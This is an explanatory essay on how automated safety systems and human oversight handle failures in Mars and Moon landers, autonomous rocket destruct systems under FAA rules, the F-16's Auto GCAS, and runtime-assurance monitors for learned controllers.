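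A few simple checks would have exposed the error. An altitude cannot be negative, and it cannot change from 3.7 kilometres to below ground in a second. The radar was also receiving echoes from the ground, which would have been impossible if the craft had been upside down. But detecting the error would not have been enough, because the software had no alternative way to land. The inquiry believed it could have had one, since the radar's several beams could have shown which way was down. It attributed the lack of such fallbacks partly to limited money and time. To save money, ESA had dropped its plans for duplicate electronics, and the engineers were working towards a launch window that comes only once every 26 months.

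The Japanese company ispace took the opposite approach with its first Moon lander, which also failed. ispace's *Landing Anomaly Identified for Future Mission Improvements* (2023) describes the last minutes of Hakuto-R Mission 1 on 26 April 2023. The lander estimated its altitude from its own motion and compared the result with a laser rangefinder pointing at the ground, and a filter rejected the rangefinder if the two differed by too much. As the lander crossed the rim of Atlas Crater, the ground below it dropped by about three kilometres, so the measured altitude jumped. The filter treated the correct reading as a fault and ignored the rangefinder from then on.

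The lander slowed to less than one metre per second, and its estimated altitude reached zero while it was still about five kilometres above the surface. The cliff accounts for three of those kilometres. The rest presumably came from errors that built up in the estimate once nothing was correcting it. At one metre per second, the remaining descent would have taken more than 80 minutes. The propellant ran out long before that, and the lander fell, hitting the Moon at over 100 metres per second.

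ispace had originally planned to land on Lacus Somniorum, a plain with few craters. It changed the site after the critical design review in February 2021, the point at which engineers approve a detailed design. Its chief technology officer, Ryo Ujiie, said at an online briefing that the company wanted to get the most out of the mission for itself and its customers, as SpaceNews reported. ispace ran many simulations of the landing, but they did not adequately represent the terrain along the new route. On the plain, a sudden jump of three kilometres would almost certainly have meant a broken rangefinder, so the filter's rule was a sensible one there. At Atlas it was wrong, and the simulations still did not include the cliff that would have shown this.

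Ujiie called the filter a deliberate choice to protect the lander against a failed sensor. When two instruments disagree, the disagreement alone doesn't reveal which is wrong, and the designers of both landers had decided in advance to treat the one pointed at the ground as wrong. A third source of information could have identified the faulty reading. Schiaparelli's software could have used the known behaviour of a capsule under a parachute, and Hakuto-R's could have used a map of the crater.

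### A failed sensor and a successful landing

ispace's concern about its rangefinder was not far-fetched. On 6 June 2025 its second lander, Resilience, crashed because the rangefinder was late in providing valid measurements, and the lander did not brake enough. ispace (2025) ruled out the guidance software and concluded that the instrument had probably deteriorated in flight or had never performed as well as expected. The corrections that ispace had made to the software after the first crash worked, according to SpacePolicyOnline's *Hardware Failure Doomed ispace’s Mission 2* (2025).

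The company had fixed the old problem, but a new rangefinder introduced another. Payload's *ispace Blames Faulty Hardware for Failed Lunar Landing* reports that Resilience carried a model that had never flown before, because the supplier of the first lander's rangefinder had stopped making it. No filter could have helped, because neither lander had a camera or other visual sensor to use in the rangefinder's place. ispace plans to add sensors and expand its testing, which it estimates will raise the cost of its next two missions by up to 1.5 billion yen (about $10 million).

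On 2 March 2025, three months before Resilience crashed, the private American company Firefly Aerospace landed its Blue Ghost spacecraft on the Moon. Physics World's *Firefly Aerospace’s Blue Ghost mission achieves perfect lunar landing* reports that it landed upright in Mare Crisium, a large basin on the near side, and inside its 100-metre target. The lander worked out its position by comparing camera images with stored maps, and chose a spot free of hazards. Space Daily's *Every private lander that reached the lunar surface before 2025* (2026) reports that it then operated for 346 hours of sunlight and about five hours of the lunar night.

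Controllers read out the altitude over the final metres and confirmed that the engines had shut down, CBS News reported, but the lander flew itself. In a company statement quoted by Scientific American, chief engineer Will Coogan said that the team had "simulated every mission scenario we could think of". ispace's engineers could have said much the same in 2023, but they had not thought of the cliff. Blue Ghost's maps and cameras gave it information about the terrain that Hakuto-R lacked, though one landing cannot show how much they contributed to its success.

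NASA had hired Blue Ghost to carry its instruments, under a programme that buys space on commercial landers. By October 2026 the programme had flown four missions, and only Blue Ghost's was a full success (Foust, 2026, *Dodging bullets and firing blanks*). Two other landers toppled over at touchdown, and Astrobotic's Peregrine could not attempt a landing because its propulsion system failed soon after launch.

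Astrobotic's next lander, the larger Griffin-1, has not flown yet. NASA (2026) announced in October that the lander had completed nearly three months of environmental testing at JPL. In mid-November it was back in Pittsburgh for final work before going to the launch site in Florida, according to Townhall's *Pittsburgh's Moon Shot* (2026). Foust reports that Astrobotic, now owned by Voyager Technologies, was still aiming to launch in late 2026, but that a NASA presentation gave January 2027 as the earliest date.

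### Could a person with instant contact have saved them?

An engineer watching Schiaparelli's descent with no signal delay would have had about 85 seconds between the sensor's saturation and the release of the parachute, much longer than a driver has to react. The lander was transmitting only a small selection of its measurements, but *ExoMars 2016 Schiaparelli Module Trajectory and Atmospheric Profiles Reconstruction* (2018) notes that these were enough to work out what had happened. An engineer who saw data indicating that the capsule was upside down beneath an open parachute would have had good reason to doubt it.

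The engineer would also have needed a command to send, though a simple one would have been enough, such as an instruction to assume that the craft was hanging straight down. Schiaparelli's designers had not planned for the lander misjudging its orientation, so they had no reason to provide such a command. If they had thought of it, they could have let the software apply it automatically. A live engineer would therefore have helped most if the lander had accepted general corrections to its estimates, which people could use for faults that nobody had foreseen.

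Once the parachute was gone, much less time remained. By a rough calculation from the inquiry's figures, nine engines of 400 newtons each could slow a 300-kilogram craft by about 8 metres per second every second, after allowing for gravity. If they had restarted within some 20 seconds of stopping, they might still have prevented the crash. But a command to restart them would not have been enough, because the software would have steered using an orientation estimate that was almost upside down, which the engineer would have had to correct first.

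ispace's controllers stayed in contact with Hakuto-R until it hit the surface, and a signal takes less than three seconds to travel to the Moon and back. Someone who could see both altitude figures and knew that the route crossed a crater rim could have recognised that the rim caused the jump. If a command to trust the rangefinder existed, sending it soon after the lander crossed the rim would probably have saved the lander. A later command might have failed even with the lander still under control. A fall from five kilometres on the Moon reaches about 127 metres per second, and the lander would have needed enough propellant to brake again.

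That knowledge was more useful before launch than during the descent. The cliff was a permanent feature of the Moon, so an engineer who ran the planned route over an accurate map could have found the problem with months to fix it. Resilience would have been harder for a live controller to save. When it last transmitted, it was 193 metres up and falling at 42 metres per second, less than five seconds from the ground. After the signal delay, a controller would have had about two seconds to notice the problem, decide what to do and have the engines respond.

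Human intervention during a landing can also cause harm. On 11 April 2019, the Israeli lander Beresheet was about 14 kilometres above the Moon when one of its inertial measurement units developed a problem. Spaceflight Now's *Errant command doomed Israeli moon lander, officials vow to try again* (2019) reports that controllers sent a command to fix it, which set off a chain of events that shut down the main engine. Ido Anteby, the head of SpaceIL, which developed the lander, said the command had made the computer restart. The computer tried five or six times to restart the engine, according to The Times of Israel's *5-6 attempts to restart Israeli moon lander’s engine failed, investigation finds*. At last contact, Beresheet was about 150 metres above the surface and descending at 500 kilometres per hour.

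## Rockets that destroy themselves under rules written before launch

Radio commands reach a rocket almost at once during launch, so people can oversee it live, and launch sites relied on this for decades. A safety officer watched the rocket's track on a screen and, if it went off course, sent a command to set off explosive charges. These tore open the propellant tanks so that the rocket would break up before it could fall nearly whole on a town. On American space launches, onboard software now usually does this job, following rules that people wrote before the flight.

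### Why launch sites replaced the officer

NASA began work on an autonomous version in the early 2000s and first flew test hardware on a small research rocket in April 2006 (Agte, Santos and Marzolf, 2025, *Modern Beyond Line of Sight T&E with Autonomous Systems*). *An Autonomous Flight Safety System*, by Bull and Lanzi, describes software that applied rules agreed in advance with the launch site's safety staff and could either replace the officer or work alongside one. In 2017 a SpaceX Falcon 9 flew from Cape Canaveral with nobody ready to press the destruct button, a first according to the journalist Jonathan O'Callaghan in *Aerospace America*.

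The change was made partly for speed, since an officer typically takes three to five seconds to decide and software takes milliseconds, Brian Hall of NASA told O'Callaghan. Another reason was that the launch site's antennas and cameras cannot follow a rocket over the horizon. Onboard software can keep checking the flight, so rockets can fly routes that the ground equipment could not cover. Launch sites also often needed 72 hours to set up their equipment for a different rocket. Burton Catledge, a retired Air Force colonel, said that SpaceX could hardly have launched once or twice a week without the autonomous system.

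### Where the debris would land

Most of the rules concern the instantaneous impact point, the place where the rocket would hit the ground if its thrust stopped now. In a normal ascent, this point moves ahead of the rocket along the planned route. If the rocket turns off course, the impact point does too, usually well before the rocket is above anyone. Crossing a flight safety limit triggers the end of the flight. Many of these limits are lines on a map that the impact point must not cross, while others restrict the rocket's altitude or direction.

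In *Flight Abort Rule Development* (2021), the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which licenses commercial launches, describes one way to derive these limits. Engineers start with the normal trajectories and every deviation from which the rocket could still complete a useful mission. They remove any trajectories that would put too many people at risk. They then simulate malfunctions to find out how far each could carry the impact point before the charges take effect, and estimate where the pieces would fall. The limit must let useful flights continue while leaving enough margin for the delay in destroying the rocket and for the spread of debris.

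The debris footprint is the area that contains, with at least 97% confidence, every hazardous piece from one breakup. That is a much stricter condition than containing 97% of the pieces, because one piece outside is enough to break it. If N pieces scatter around a centre in a normal (bell-shaped) distribution, the edge of the footprint has to lie n standard deviations away, where

n = √(−2 ln(1 − 0.97^(1/N)))

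The value of n is about 2.6 for a single piece and about 4.1 for 127 pieces, the total in the FAA's worked example. Engineers then widen the area to allow for pieces that bounce, roll or explode.

Destroying a rocket scatters debris that might not otherwise have fallen, so the regulations forbid limits that would make an abort more dangerous to the public than letting the flight continue. On 25 January 2018, a European Ariane 5 took off from French Guiana in the wrong direction and passed over the town of Kourou, but still put its two satellites into orbit. The FAA cites this flight to explain that a healthy rocket on the wrong course may continue if the risk along that course would have been acceptable for a planned mission. Otherwise, the flight must end before the risk exceeds that level.

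### How many casualties are acceptable

US regulations (eCFR, *Safety criteria*) allow a launch only if the expected number of casualties among the general public is at most 0.0001, or one per 10,000 such launches. The risk to any one member of the public may not exceed one in a million. Both limits apply to averages over all the ways a flight might go, so they would permit a failure that could hurt many people if it were rare enough.

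The regulations therefore include another measure, conditional expected casualties. This is the average number of casualties if a particular failure happens, calculated as though the rocket had no destruct system. Suppose a rocket breaks into 127 hazardous pieces and each endangers ten square metres. Together they endanger 1,270 square metres, or 0.00127 square kilometres. If the area below has 25 people per square kilometre, all outdoors and evenly spread, the average is 0.00127 × 25, or about 0.03 casualties.

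The result determines how reliable the flight safety system has to be. Agte and colleagues give the reliability standard for the most demanding category. The FAA's *Reduced Reliability Flight Safety System Design, Test, and Documentation* (2025), a draft issued for comment, proposes one for the middle category.

| Conditional expected casualties | Flight safety system | Required reliability, at 95% confidence | Population density that gives such a result in the example |
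|---|---|---|---|
| Above 0.01 | Highly reliable | 0.999 | 25 people per square kilometre (0.03) |
| 0.001 to 0.01 | Less demanding standard | 0.900 (draft) | 5 people per square kilometre (0.006) |
| 0.001 or below | None required on this ground | – | 1 person per 2 square kilometres (0.0006) |

These thresholds apply to areas the launch operator does not control. An operator can also try to persuade the FAA that its rocket has proved reliable enough to fly a given phase without a destruct system. According to the FAA, launches from remote places and rocket stages that cross only thinly populated land have usually fallen into the middle category.

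A second invented example shows why the highest category is so strict. Let a rocket have a one-in-20 chance of going off course near a city, with 0.5 expected casualties if nothing stops it and 0.0001 if the destruct system works. Without the system, the expected number of casualties per launch is 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.025, which is 250 times the limit. With a reliability of 0.999 it is

0.05 × (0.999 × 0.0001 + 0.001 × 0.5) ≈ 0.00003

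This is well within the limit. With a reliability of 0.9, it would still be 25 times the limit, almost entirely because the system would fail one time in ten.

To show a reliability of 0.999 at 95% confidence by trials alone, engineers would need 2,995 consecutive successes, and 29 to show 0.900. They do not destroy rockets to prove either figure, and even for 0.900 the FAA's draft would accept compliance with its design rules, component tests and checks of the whole system before flight. The value of this evidence therefore depends on whether the tests reproduce what the system must do in flight.

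### What a second of delay costs

After a rocket crosses a limit, its impact point keeps moving until the thrust stops. If it moves at one kilometre per second, each second of delay adds a kilometre to the margin needed between the limit and the people behind it. An officer who takes three to five seconds to decide adds three to five kilometres, while a computer that takes five milliseconds adds five metres. In either case, receivers, valves and other hardware typically add less than a second, and so up to another kilometre. The impact point also speeds up as the rocket approaches orbital velocity, so the same delay requires a wider margin late in the ascent.

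According to the FAA, the human delay is usually the largest and is very uncertain. Its guidance calls for operators to measure this delay by showing officers simulated failures, including some with noisy data. Officers typically take longer when the rocket looked normal until it failed. Some train to act before the rocket reaches a limit, which makes the delay negative, but they may then destroy a rocket that would have stayed within it. In August 1998, an exposed wire shorted a Titan IV's guidance computer about 40 seconds after launch, and the destruct command followed at 45 seconds.

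A wider margin requires moving the limit closer to the planned route, where it may end flights that are off course but harmless. Some routes leave no room for a wider margin.

### Gates, and what to do without data

Some routes to orbit cross populated land. A conditional limit, often called a gate, lets a rocket through only if it is on a useful trajectory and shows no sign of trouble. At the last gate before orbit, for example, the software may check that the rocket can still reach an orbit whose lowest point is above 70 nautical miles (130 kilometres). It may also check tank pressure or whether the engine is producing the expected acceleration. Engineers typically extend the expected range of each reading by 20% to allow for uncertainty. After the last gate, the operator may switch off the destruct system if destroying the rocket would no longer materially reduce the danger and no especially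 risky step, such as an engine start, remains.

A rocket that has become erratic should not pass a gate either. The FAA's guidance favors quantitative rules over an officer's impression, and recommends measures such as the rate of rotation, growing oscillation or an impact point that has stopped advancing. An officer, where there is one, should also be free to act on any other sign of erratic flight, but the guidance calls sufficient quantitative rules "a far more reliable solution", for the mission as well as for safety. It accepts an "obviously erratic" rule as a precaution against unforeseen failures, but does not allow an operator to rely on it for foreseeable ones.

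Rules based on numbers need data, and when the data is lost, the rocket may be out of control or may be flying perfectly with a broken sensor. The software usually starts a countdown and ends the flight if the data does not return in time. If the nearest limit is 30 kilometres from the impact point, and the impact point could approach it at one kilometre per second, the software can wait just under 30 seconds. Over a populated area, the FAA advises making the countdown long enough for a rocket flying normally to pass beyond the people below.

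### Core, wrapper and mission data

The US Space Force, which governs destruct systems on uncrewed launches from its sites, had approved only one autonomous system by August 2024. NASA's *Considerations for Using Autonomous Flight Termination Software in Crewed Launch Vehicles* (2024) divides that system's software into three parts. The Core Autonomous Safety Software evaluates the rules. A wrapper connects the core to a particular computer and its sensors, and carries the core's decision to the firing circuits. The mission data load contains the limits, gates and timers for one flight.

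This division lets launch companies reuse the approved core instead of writing and certifying the most sensitive code again for each rocket. The mission data file changes with the route, so most of the judgement that an officer once exercised during the flight now goes into preparing it. Agte and colleagues describe how engineers calculate the boundaries in advance, encode them in tables and protect them with a digital signature during loading. The signature shows that nobody has altered the file since it was signed, but it cannot detect a boundary drawn in the wrong place, which the software would enforce as exactly as a correct one. Wrong inputs do get through, as they did with the Ariane 5 that passed over Kourou, and the FAA attributes launches in the wrong direction mostly to them.

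Before the launch site accepts a unit, the supplier shakes it, heats and cools it, and exposes it to electromagnetic interference. Engineers run the software against a simulated flight, first on its own and then on the real hardware. They deliberately introduce faults and test the complete chain with the mission data loaded. The units combine satellite navigation with inertial sensors, and some add a barometric altimeter, so that the decision to destroy the rocket does not depend on a single instrument.

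### Two ways to be wrong

A destruct system can fail to fire when it should, or fire when it should not, and protecting against one error can make the other more likely. Suppose a rocket carries two independent units, either of which can destroy it. If each has a one-in-1,000 chance of failing when needed, the chance that both fail is one in a million. But if each also has a one-in-1,000 chance of firing by mistake, the chance that at least one does is about two in 1,000. If both units had to agree before the rocket was destroyed, the chance of destroying it by mistake would be one in a million, but the chance of failing to destroy it when needed would be about two in 1,000.

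When an uncrewed rocket goes off course, failing to destroy it can kill people on the ground, while destroying a sound rocket by mistake usually loses only the rocket and its cargo. Designers therefore lean toward destruction. In many cases, the system destroys the rocket after a single unrecoverable software error. The FAA's 2025 draft still counts a mistaken destruction as a reliability failure.

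Destroying a crewed rocket by mistake would kill the crew before their escape system could carry them away. NASA (2023) calls the mechanism "fail-destruct" rather than fail-safe, and requires the firing circuits on crewed rockets to withstand any two faults without going off. A second unit does not help prevent accidental firing, so each unit needs its own inhibits, which are breaks in the circuit that must all close before the charges can fire. The Space Force's rules for uncrewed rockets also call for inhibits and an arming switch, but mainly to protect workers at the pad. The switch may be part of the ground equipment, and nobody has to monitor the inhibits in flight. An inhibit could therefore fail unnoticed during the ascent, and the next fault could then set off the charges.

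Crewed flights also require changes to the software. It has to tolerate a fault without destroying the rocket, and designers have to consider whether people should be able to override it. It may also have to delay destruction while the crew escape. At one kilometre per second, a two-second delay would cut two kilometres from the distance that automation had saved.

### Starship's 40 seconds

On 20 April 2023 SpaceX launched its Starship spacecraft on top of its Super Heavy booster for the first time, from the coast of Texas. The rocket went off course, lost altitude and began to tumble. According to a SpaceX statement republished by Tesla Oracle, the autonomous system then issued a destruct command and "fired all detonators as expected". The rocket did not break up until about 40 seconds later, 237 seconds after engine ignition.

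The software had apparently worked as intended, but the explosives had not. Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, said the system took much too long to rupture the tanks and needed a longer detonation cord. He added that the denser air at lower altitude had probably helped break up the rocket. Charlie Garcia, an engineer at another company who studied the video frame by frame, noticed gas venting shortly after the three-minute mark. He thought the charges might have gone off without igniting the propellant, and suggested that such a powerful rocket needed a bigger explosion.

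The debris fell into the Gulf of Mexico, and the route over water protected people even though the destruct system was late. Donald Edberg, a professor of launch vehicle design, told O'Callaghan that the rocket could have killed people if it had headed in another direction. The FAA measures delay until the abort is complete, so it includes the full 40 seconds, which was about ten times the human decision time that the software had saved. A safety officer could not have done better, because the officer's command would have set off the same charges.

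The FAA closed the investigation that September, citing multiple root causes and 63 corrective actions for the launch as a whole (FAA, 2023). One of the actions was further analysis and testing of safety-critical systems, including the autonomous destruct system. SpaceX said it had "enhanced and requalified" the system, and its general manager for Starship said in mid-September that workers were installing a new one on the next vehicle. Neither the FAA in its announcement nor SpaceX in its statement explained why the earlier tests had missed the problem.

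Later evidence is more encouraging. On the seventh test flight, in January 2025, a propellant leak led to a fire and the upper stage's engines shut down. SpaceX said the safety systems then destroyed the stage as expected, before it could leave its permitted path (Zafar, *SpaceX Spills The Beans On Starship Flight 7’s Surprising Mid-Air Explosion*). This involved only the upper stage, so it did not repeat the conditions of April 2023.

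Destroying a rocket promptly also leaves debris in the air. The FAA's guidance assumes that every abort produces some hazardous debris. Starship's route crosses busy airspace over the Caribbean, but in 2022 the agency expected the effect on air traffic to be "minor or minimal". ProPublica reports that the actual effect has been far different, and that three of the five Starships launched in 2025 exploded at unexpected points on their flight path.

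### What is lost with the officer

Researchers at Ohio State University have questioned whether software can take over everything the officer did. They work in cognitive systems engineering, which studies how people and machines share the work of noticing and deciding. For *Examining autonomous flight safety systems from a cognitive systems engineering perspective*, a study partly sponsored by the FAA, Keller, IJtsma and Newton (2023) interviewed mission controllers, regulators and engineers. They found that the use of these systems depends on four assumptions: the system is fully autonomous, the safety analysis before the flight was exhaustive, the system will respond appropriately to the world, and software can capture an officer's expertise. They are especially concerned because destroying a rocket is instantaneous and irreversible, whereas a guard that briefly takes over an aircraft's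 steering can hand control back.

The assumption of full autonomy is the easiest to dispute, since people still set the limits, load the data and approve the launch. Air Force commander Wayne Monteith, who oversaw the 2017 Falcon 9 launch at the Cape, found it "very tense" despite his confidence in the system. If something had gone wrong, he said, "I was the one who approved it," so his responsibility had moved to a decision he made before liftoff.

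The analysis also cannot cover every possible trajectory, as the FAA acknowledges, so the agency asks for a sufficient set that includes the extremes. This gap matters less for a rocket than it did for the landers on Mars and the Moon, because designers do not have to foresee every cause of a deviation. A limit on the impact point works whatever has pushed the rocket off course. Designers must still ensure that the software has the rocket's correct position. An officer could compare radar, video and the rocket's own signals, and might notice that one of them made no sense.

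Officers could also make the wrong decision. In May 2017, four minutes into the first flight of Rocket Lab's Electron, a safety officer lost contact with the rocket and destroyed it. The company later traced the loss of data to a programming error in ground equipment that onboard software would not have needed. When a Chinese Long March 3B veered off course in February 1996, nobody used its destruct system. Wayne Eleazer, a retired US Air Force officer, says the authorities feared hitting valuable buildings near the launch site. The rocket crashed close to a village and killed six people according to the Chinese government, or hundreds according to independent reports. A rule fixed in advance would have removed the hesitation only if its authors had put the villagers' safety ahead of the buildings.

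Defenders of the autonomous systems can also cite safeguards against false firing. Agte and colleagues describe units that arm only during defined phases of the mission and circuits in which no single hardware failure can set off the charges. They accept that automation moves complexity from the launch site into testing and verification rather than removing it. By December 2025 the technology had not spread from the Space Force to the other US military services.

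Bull and Lanzi's option of running the software alongside an officer would recover some of the lost judgement. If the officer could send a destruct command but not block the software's, the software would act just as fast, and a person could still react to something nobody had foreseen. However, the launch site would have to keep its radio equipment, and a mistake like the one that destroyed the Electron would again be possible. If the officer could veto the software, it would have to wait for an answer, and the limits would have to move back by several kilometres to allow for the delay.

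## Fighter jets that take over when the pilot cannot respond

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) on American F-16 and F-35 fighters has to save the aircraft and the pilot and then hand back control, unlike a rocket's destruct system. It combines a runtime monitor, which detects an imminent crash, with a simple backup controller that pulls the aircraft up.

The system is designed to prevent crashes in which a pilot flies an undamaged aircraft into the ground. These can happen when a hard turn drains enough blood from the pilot's brain to cause unconsciousness, or when the pilot becomes disoriented or fixates on a target. Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* cites US Air Force statistics that attribute 26% of aircraft losses and 75% of F-16 pilot deaths to such crashes.

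### Ten seconds over Arizona

On 5 May 2016 a student pilot passed out in an F-16 while turning at nearly 9 g (nine times the force of gravity). *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes how the aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet (5,200 metres) to below 8,000 feet in less than ten seconds. The student's instructor, watching from another aircraft, radioed "two recover" at 12,500, 11,000 and 9,000 feet. At about the time of the third call, the automatic ground collision avoidance system (Auto GCAS) rolled the wings level and pulled up. The aircraft recovered less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

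In *Testers at Edwards meet with Auto GCAS survivor*, the student told Thuloweit that he woke to the instructor's voice, was confused for about a second and then began to pull up. The automatic recovery had already started by then.

The instructor was watching in real time and could speak to the student instantly. He noticed the danger thousands of feet before the system acted, but the student could not hear him, and he had no other way to intervene. A button to start the recovery himself might have let him begin it up to about four seconds sooner. On most flights, though, nobody outside the aircraft is watching that closely.

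### Predicting the recovery

Auto GCAS repeatedly calculates the path the aircraft would follow if the recovery started now. On the F-16, the recovery is always to roll until the wings are level and then pull up at 5 g. The computer compares the predicted path with the terrain ahead, using an onboard elevation map and adding a safety buffer. The pilot keeps full control until the path touches the buffered terrain, at which point the autopilot takes over.

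A fixed altitude alarm would not work because the height an aircraft needs to pull out of a dive depends on its speed. By a rough calculation, an aircraft diving at 45 degrees and 400 knots, with its wings already level, loses about 1,000 feet during a 5 g pull if its speed stays constant. At twice the speed, it loses four times as much. An alarm set high enough for the faster dive would go off constantly in ordinary low-level flying.

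The autopilot holds the manoeuvre until the aircraft is on course to clear the ground, then returns control. Engineers call this a latch. Without it, control could switch back and forth between pilot and computer. The pilot can interrupt the manoeuvre. Host reports in *Lockheed Martin begins integration of Auto GCAS into F-35As* that the system first prompts the pilot to act and takes over only if the pilot does not respond.

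### Why it waits

Fighter pilots often dive towards the ground on purpose, so an automatic recovery system that acted early would keep interrupting them. In a 1995 study, pilots dived at various angles and speeds, started a recovery when they were no longer comfortable, and rated their timing and anxiety. Engineers used the results to decide that an automatic recovery does not count as a nuisance if it starts less than 1.5 seconds before the last moment at which the aircraft could still clear the ground, because an alert pilot would already have pulled up by then. In the 45-degree dive, the aircraft descends about 700 feet in 1.5 seconds.

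One pilot told researchers that a single false "fly-up" would probably lead pilots to switch the system off. The designers therefore ranked their requirements in this order:

1. Do no harm.
2. Do not interfere.
3. Prevent collisions.

Under the first heading, Auto GCAS must not start a recovery during aerial refuelling, when the aircraft is too slow to complete it, or when equipment the system relies on has failed. Under the second, it must stay inactive during landings, and pilots can switch it off or choose a setting with smaller buffers for low flying. Hobbs and colleagues report that pilots trusted the system more because they could switch it off and because they already knew the recovery manoeuvre from training.

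Preventing collisions comes last because a system prevents none if pilots switch it off. If an over-cautious version could stop every crash but half the pilots disabled it, it would stop only half. The US Air Force Research Laboratory estimates in *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* that the actual system can prevent 98% of fatal F-16 crashes of this kind. By contrast, designers of destruct systems for uncrewed rockets usually prefer a false alarm to a missed one.

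Pilots were wary at first, but Mark Ruddell of the Air Force Safety Center told Cremedas (2022), in *Software Saves Lives*, that they had gone from saying "I don't like the computer flying my airplane" to asking when their own aircraft would get the system. *Nuisance-free Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System Design* (2025) keeps the first two requirements for newer designs and finds that methods for avoiding other aircraft cannot simply be reused, because most ignore these requirements.

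### Tests and saves

Air Combat Command reports that the laboratory's test programme, which ended in autumn 2010, covered 103 flights and 1,670 automatic fly-ups without a failure. If the fly-ups were independent and typical of real emergencies, we could be 95% confident that fewer than about one in 560 fails. But real emergencies may include equipment faults and combinations of conditions that the testers did not try.

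The Air Force introduced the system on its F-16s in 2014 (Thuloweit dates the first installations to 2013) and had it on more than 600 by 2016. The F-35 received it in 2019. Lockheed Martin, which helped develop the system, quotes an F-35 programme office estimate that the system will prevent more than 26 ground collisions over the fleet's service life. *Airmen work on the life-saving automatic ground collision avoidance system* (Teichmann, 2026) reports that the Air Force was still expanding and upgrading the F-16 version in April 2026.

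The anti-crash system has saved at least 13 pilots and 12 F-16s, according to the latest count. Tal Galor, head of Lockheed Martin's Israeli subsidiary, gave those figures on 2 December 2026 when she announced that Israel's F-16s would get the system, JNS reported in *Lockheed Martin to equip Israeli F-16s with anti-crash system*.

In 2022 the Air Force Safety Center credited the system with saving 15 people, including the pilots in three F-22 incidents. Lockheed Martin considered only one of those three a definite save. Adding all three pilots to the latest figure would give at least 16. The counts differ because deciding whether the system saved someone means judging what would have happened without it. In 2016, for example, the student had started to pull up by himself, and nobody can be certain that he would have been too late.

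### The rule for switching

Auto GCAS is an example of runtime assurance, in which a monitor checks a controller's commands during operation and changes any unsafe ones. When the monitor switches entirely to a backup controller, engineers call this the Simplex architecture. According to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025), it was originally meant to let engineers safely test new controllers on critical systems.

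The primary controller can be a human pilot, complex software or a neural network, and nobody has to prove that it is safe. It may act as long as the simple backup could take over in the next state and keep the machine safe from then on. This is stricter than requiring the machine to be safe now. A car driving toward a wall at 100 miles per hour from two feet away has not hit anything yet, but no command can prevent the crash.

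Let *x* be the machine's current state, such as its position and speed, and let *u* be the command that the primary controller proposes. The monitor predicts the next state, *F(x, u)*, and simulates the backup from there for *N* steps. Write *b(i)* for the simulated state after *i* steps, so that *b(0) = F(x, u)*. The monitor allows *u* only if

*b(i)* is in *A* for every *i* from 0 to *N* − 1, and *b(N)* is in *B*

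*A* is the set of all states that break no safety limit. *B* is a smaller set within *A* where the backup can keep the machine indefinitely, for example by holding it still or, for an aircraft, by circling at a safe height. If either part of the condition fails, the backup takes over.

The guarantee holds at every step if the machine starts in a state from which the backup can recover it. Any command that passes the check leads to another such state. If a command fails the check, the machine starts the recovery from its current state, which the monitor has already found to be safe. The primary controller therefore cannot put the machine in a state from which the backup cannot recover it.

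For example, a car might be 60 metres from a wall and moving towards it at 20 metres per second. Its brakes can slow it by 5 metres per second every second, so it needs *v²*/10 metres to stop from a speed of *v*. Its controller commands an acceleration of 2 metres per second every second, and the monitor checks each half-second in advance.

| Time of check | Speed half a second later | Distance left by then | Distance needed to stop | Decision |
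|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 21 m/s | 49.75 m | 44.1 m | Allow |
| 0.5 s | 22 m/s | 39.0 m | 48.4 m | Brake instead |

At the second check, the car is travelling at 21 metres per second and is almost 50 metres from the wall. Full braking stops it in 44.1 metres, about 5.7 metres short of the wall, but braking half a second later would not have stopped it in time.

With a formula for the stopping distance, engineers can work out the safe region beforehand, which makes this check easy. That calculation may be impractical for a fighter above mountains, so Auto GCAS predicts the recovery on board. Hobbs and colleagues point out that such predictions become less accurate the further ahead they go.

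### What the guarantee depends on

The proof applies to the car in the calculation, and a real car may behave differently. On a wet road, the brakes might slow it by only 4 metres per second every second. The monitor would still start braking at 49.75 metres, but the car would need 55.1 metres to stop and would hit the wall at about 6.6 metres per second (24 km/h). A sensor that overestimated the distance by six metres would also cause a collision, but at a much lower speed.

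Engineers can allow for such errors by assuming the worst brakes and the worst sensor reading they consider plausible. A monitor designed for wet brakes would have intervened at the first check. But it would also intervene unnecessarily on dry roads, and this kind of interference leads pilots to switch a system off.

Auto GCAS similarly needs an accurate position, a good model of how the aircraft flies and a correct map. It cannot avoid a hill or tower missing from its terrain data. It also needs a recovery manoeuvre that works. The F-16 has only one, so in some places the system may have to act while a turn could still have avoided the ground. A related system for avoiding other aircraft chooses among nine manoeuvres, so it can wait until only one still works. Auto GCAS cannot recover an aircraft that is flying too slowly to pull up, and it alerts the pilot when this is the case.

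An F-16 crash in South Korea on 6 May 2023 shows how one fault can create an emergency and disable the protection against it. According to the *United States Air Force Aircraft Accident Investigation Board Report*, the aircraft partly lost electrical power in cloud 11 seconds after take-off. The automatic ground collision avoidance system (Auto GCAS) registered a failure, which also disabled the control that lets a disoriented pilot trigger an automatic recovery. The main horizon display kept moving but gave no warning that it had become unreliable. The pilot tried to compare it with the standby display, lost track of which way was up and ejected 710 feet above the ground, suffering minor injuries.

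Auto GCAS was right to shut down, because a system without data on which way is up could roll the aircraft over and pull it into the ground, which the designers had specifically tried to prevent. But their "do no harm" rule could not help the pilot, who needed a backup with its own power and its own way to detect the horizon.

### Guarding controllers that learn

Runtime assurance suits neural networks because engineers can check the monitor and backup without understanding the network. They can also retrain the network without repeating those checks. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) proposes Simplex as the last layer of protection for learning-enabled systems, on the grounds that no amount of testing and analysis before deployment can rule out situations that nobody anticipated.

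*Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction* (Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues, 2026) applied the scheme to mobile robots that follow a path. The primary controller had learned by imitating examples. As conditions changed, the robot computed the region from which each of its several backup controllers could recover. This restricts the learned controller less than a single backup with one fixed region would. The robot stayed safe even when the researchers introduced faults.

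Outright switching can be jerky and discards everything the primary controller was trying to do. A gentler filter picks the safe command closest to the one the controller proposed. In the car example, this filter would have braked at about 2.2 metres per second every second, instead of 5, for the next half-second, but would then have needed full braking the rest of the way.

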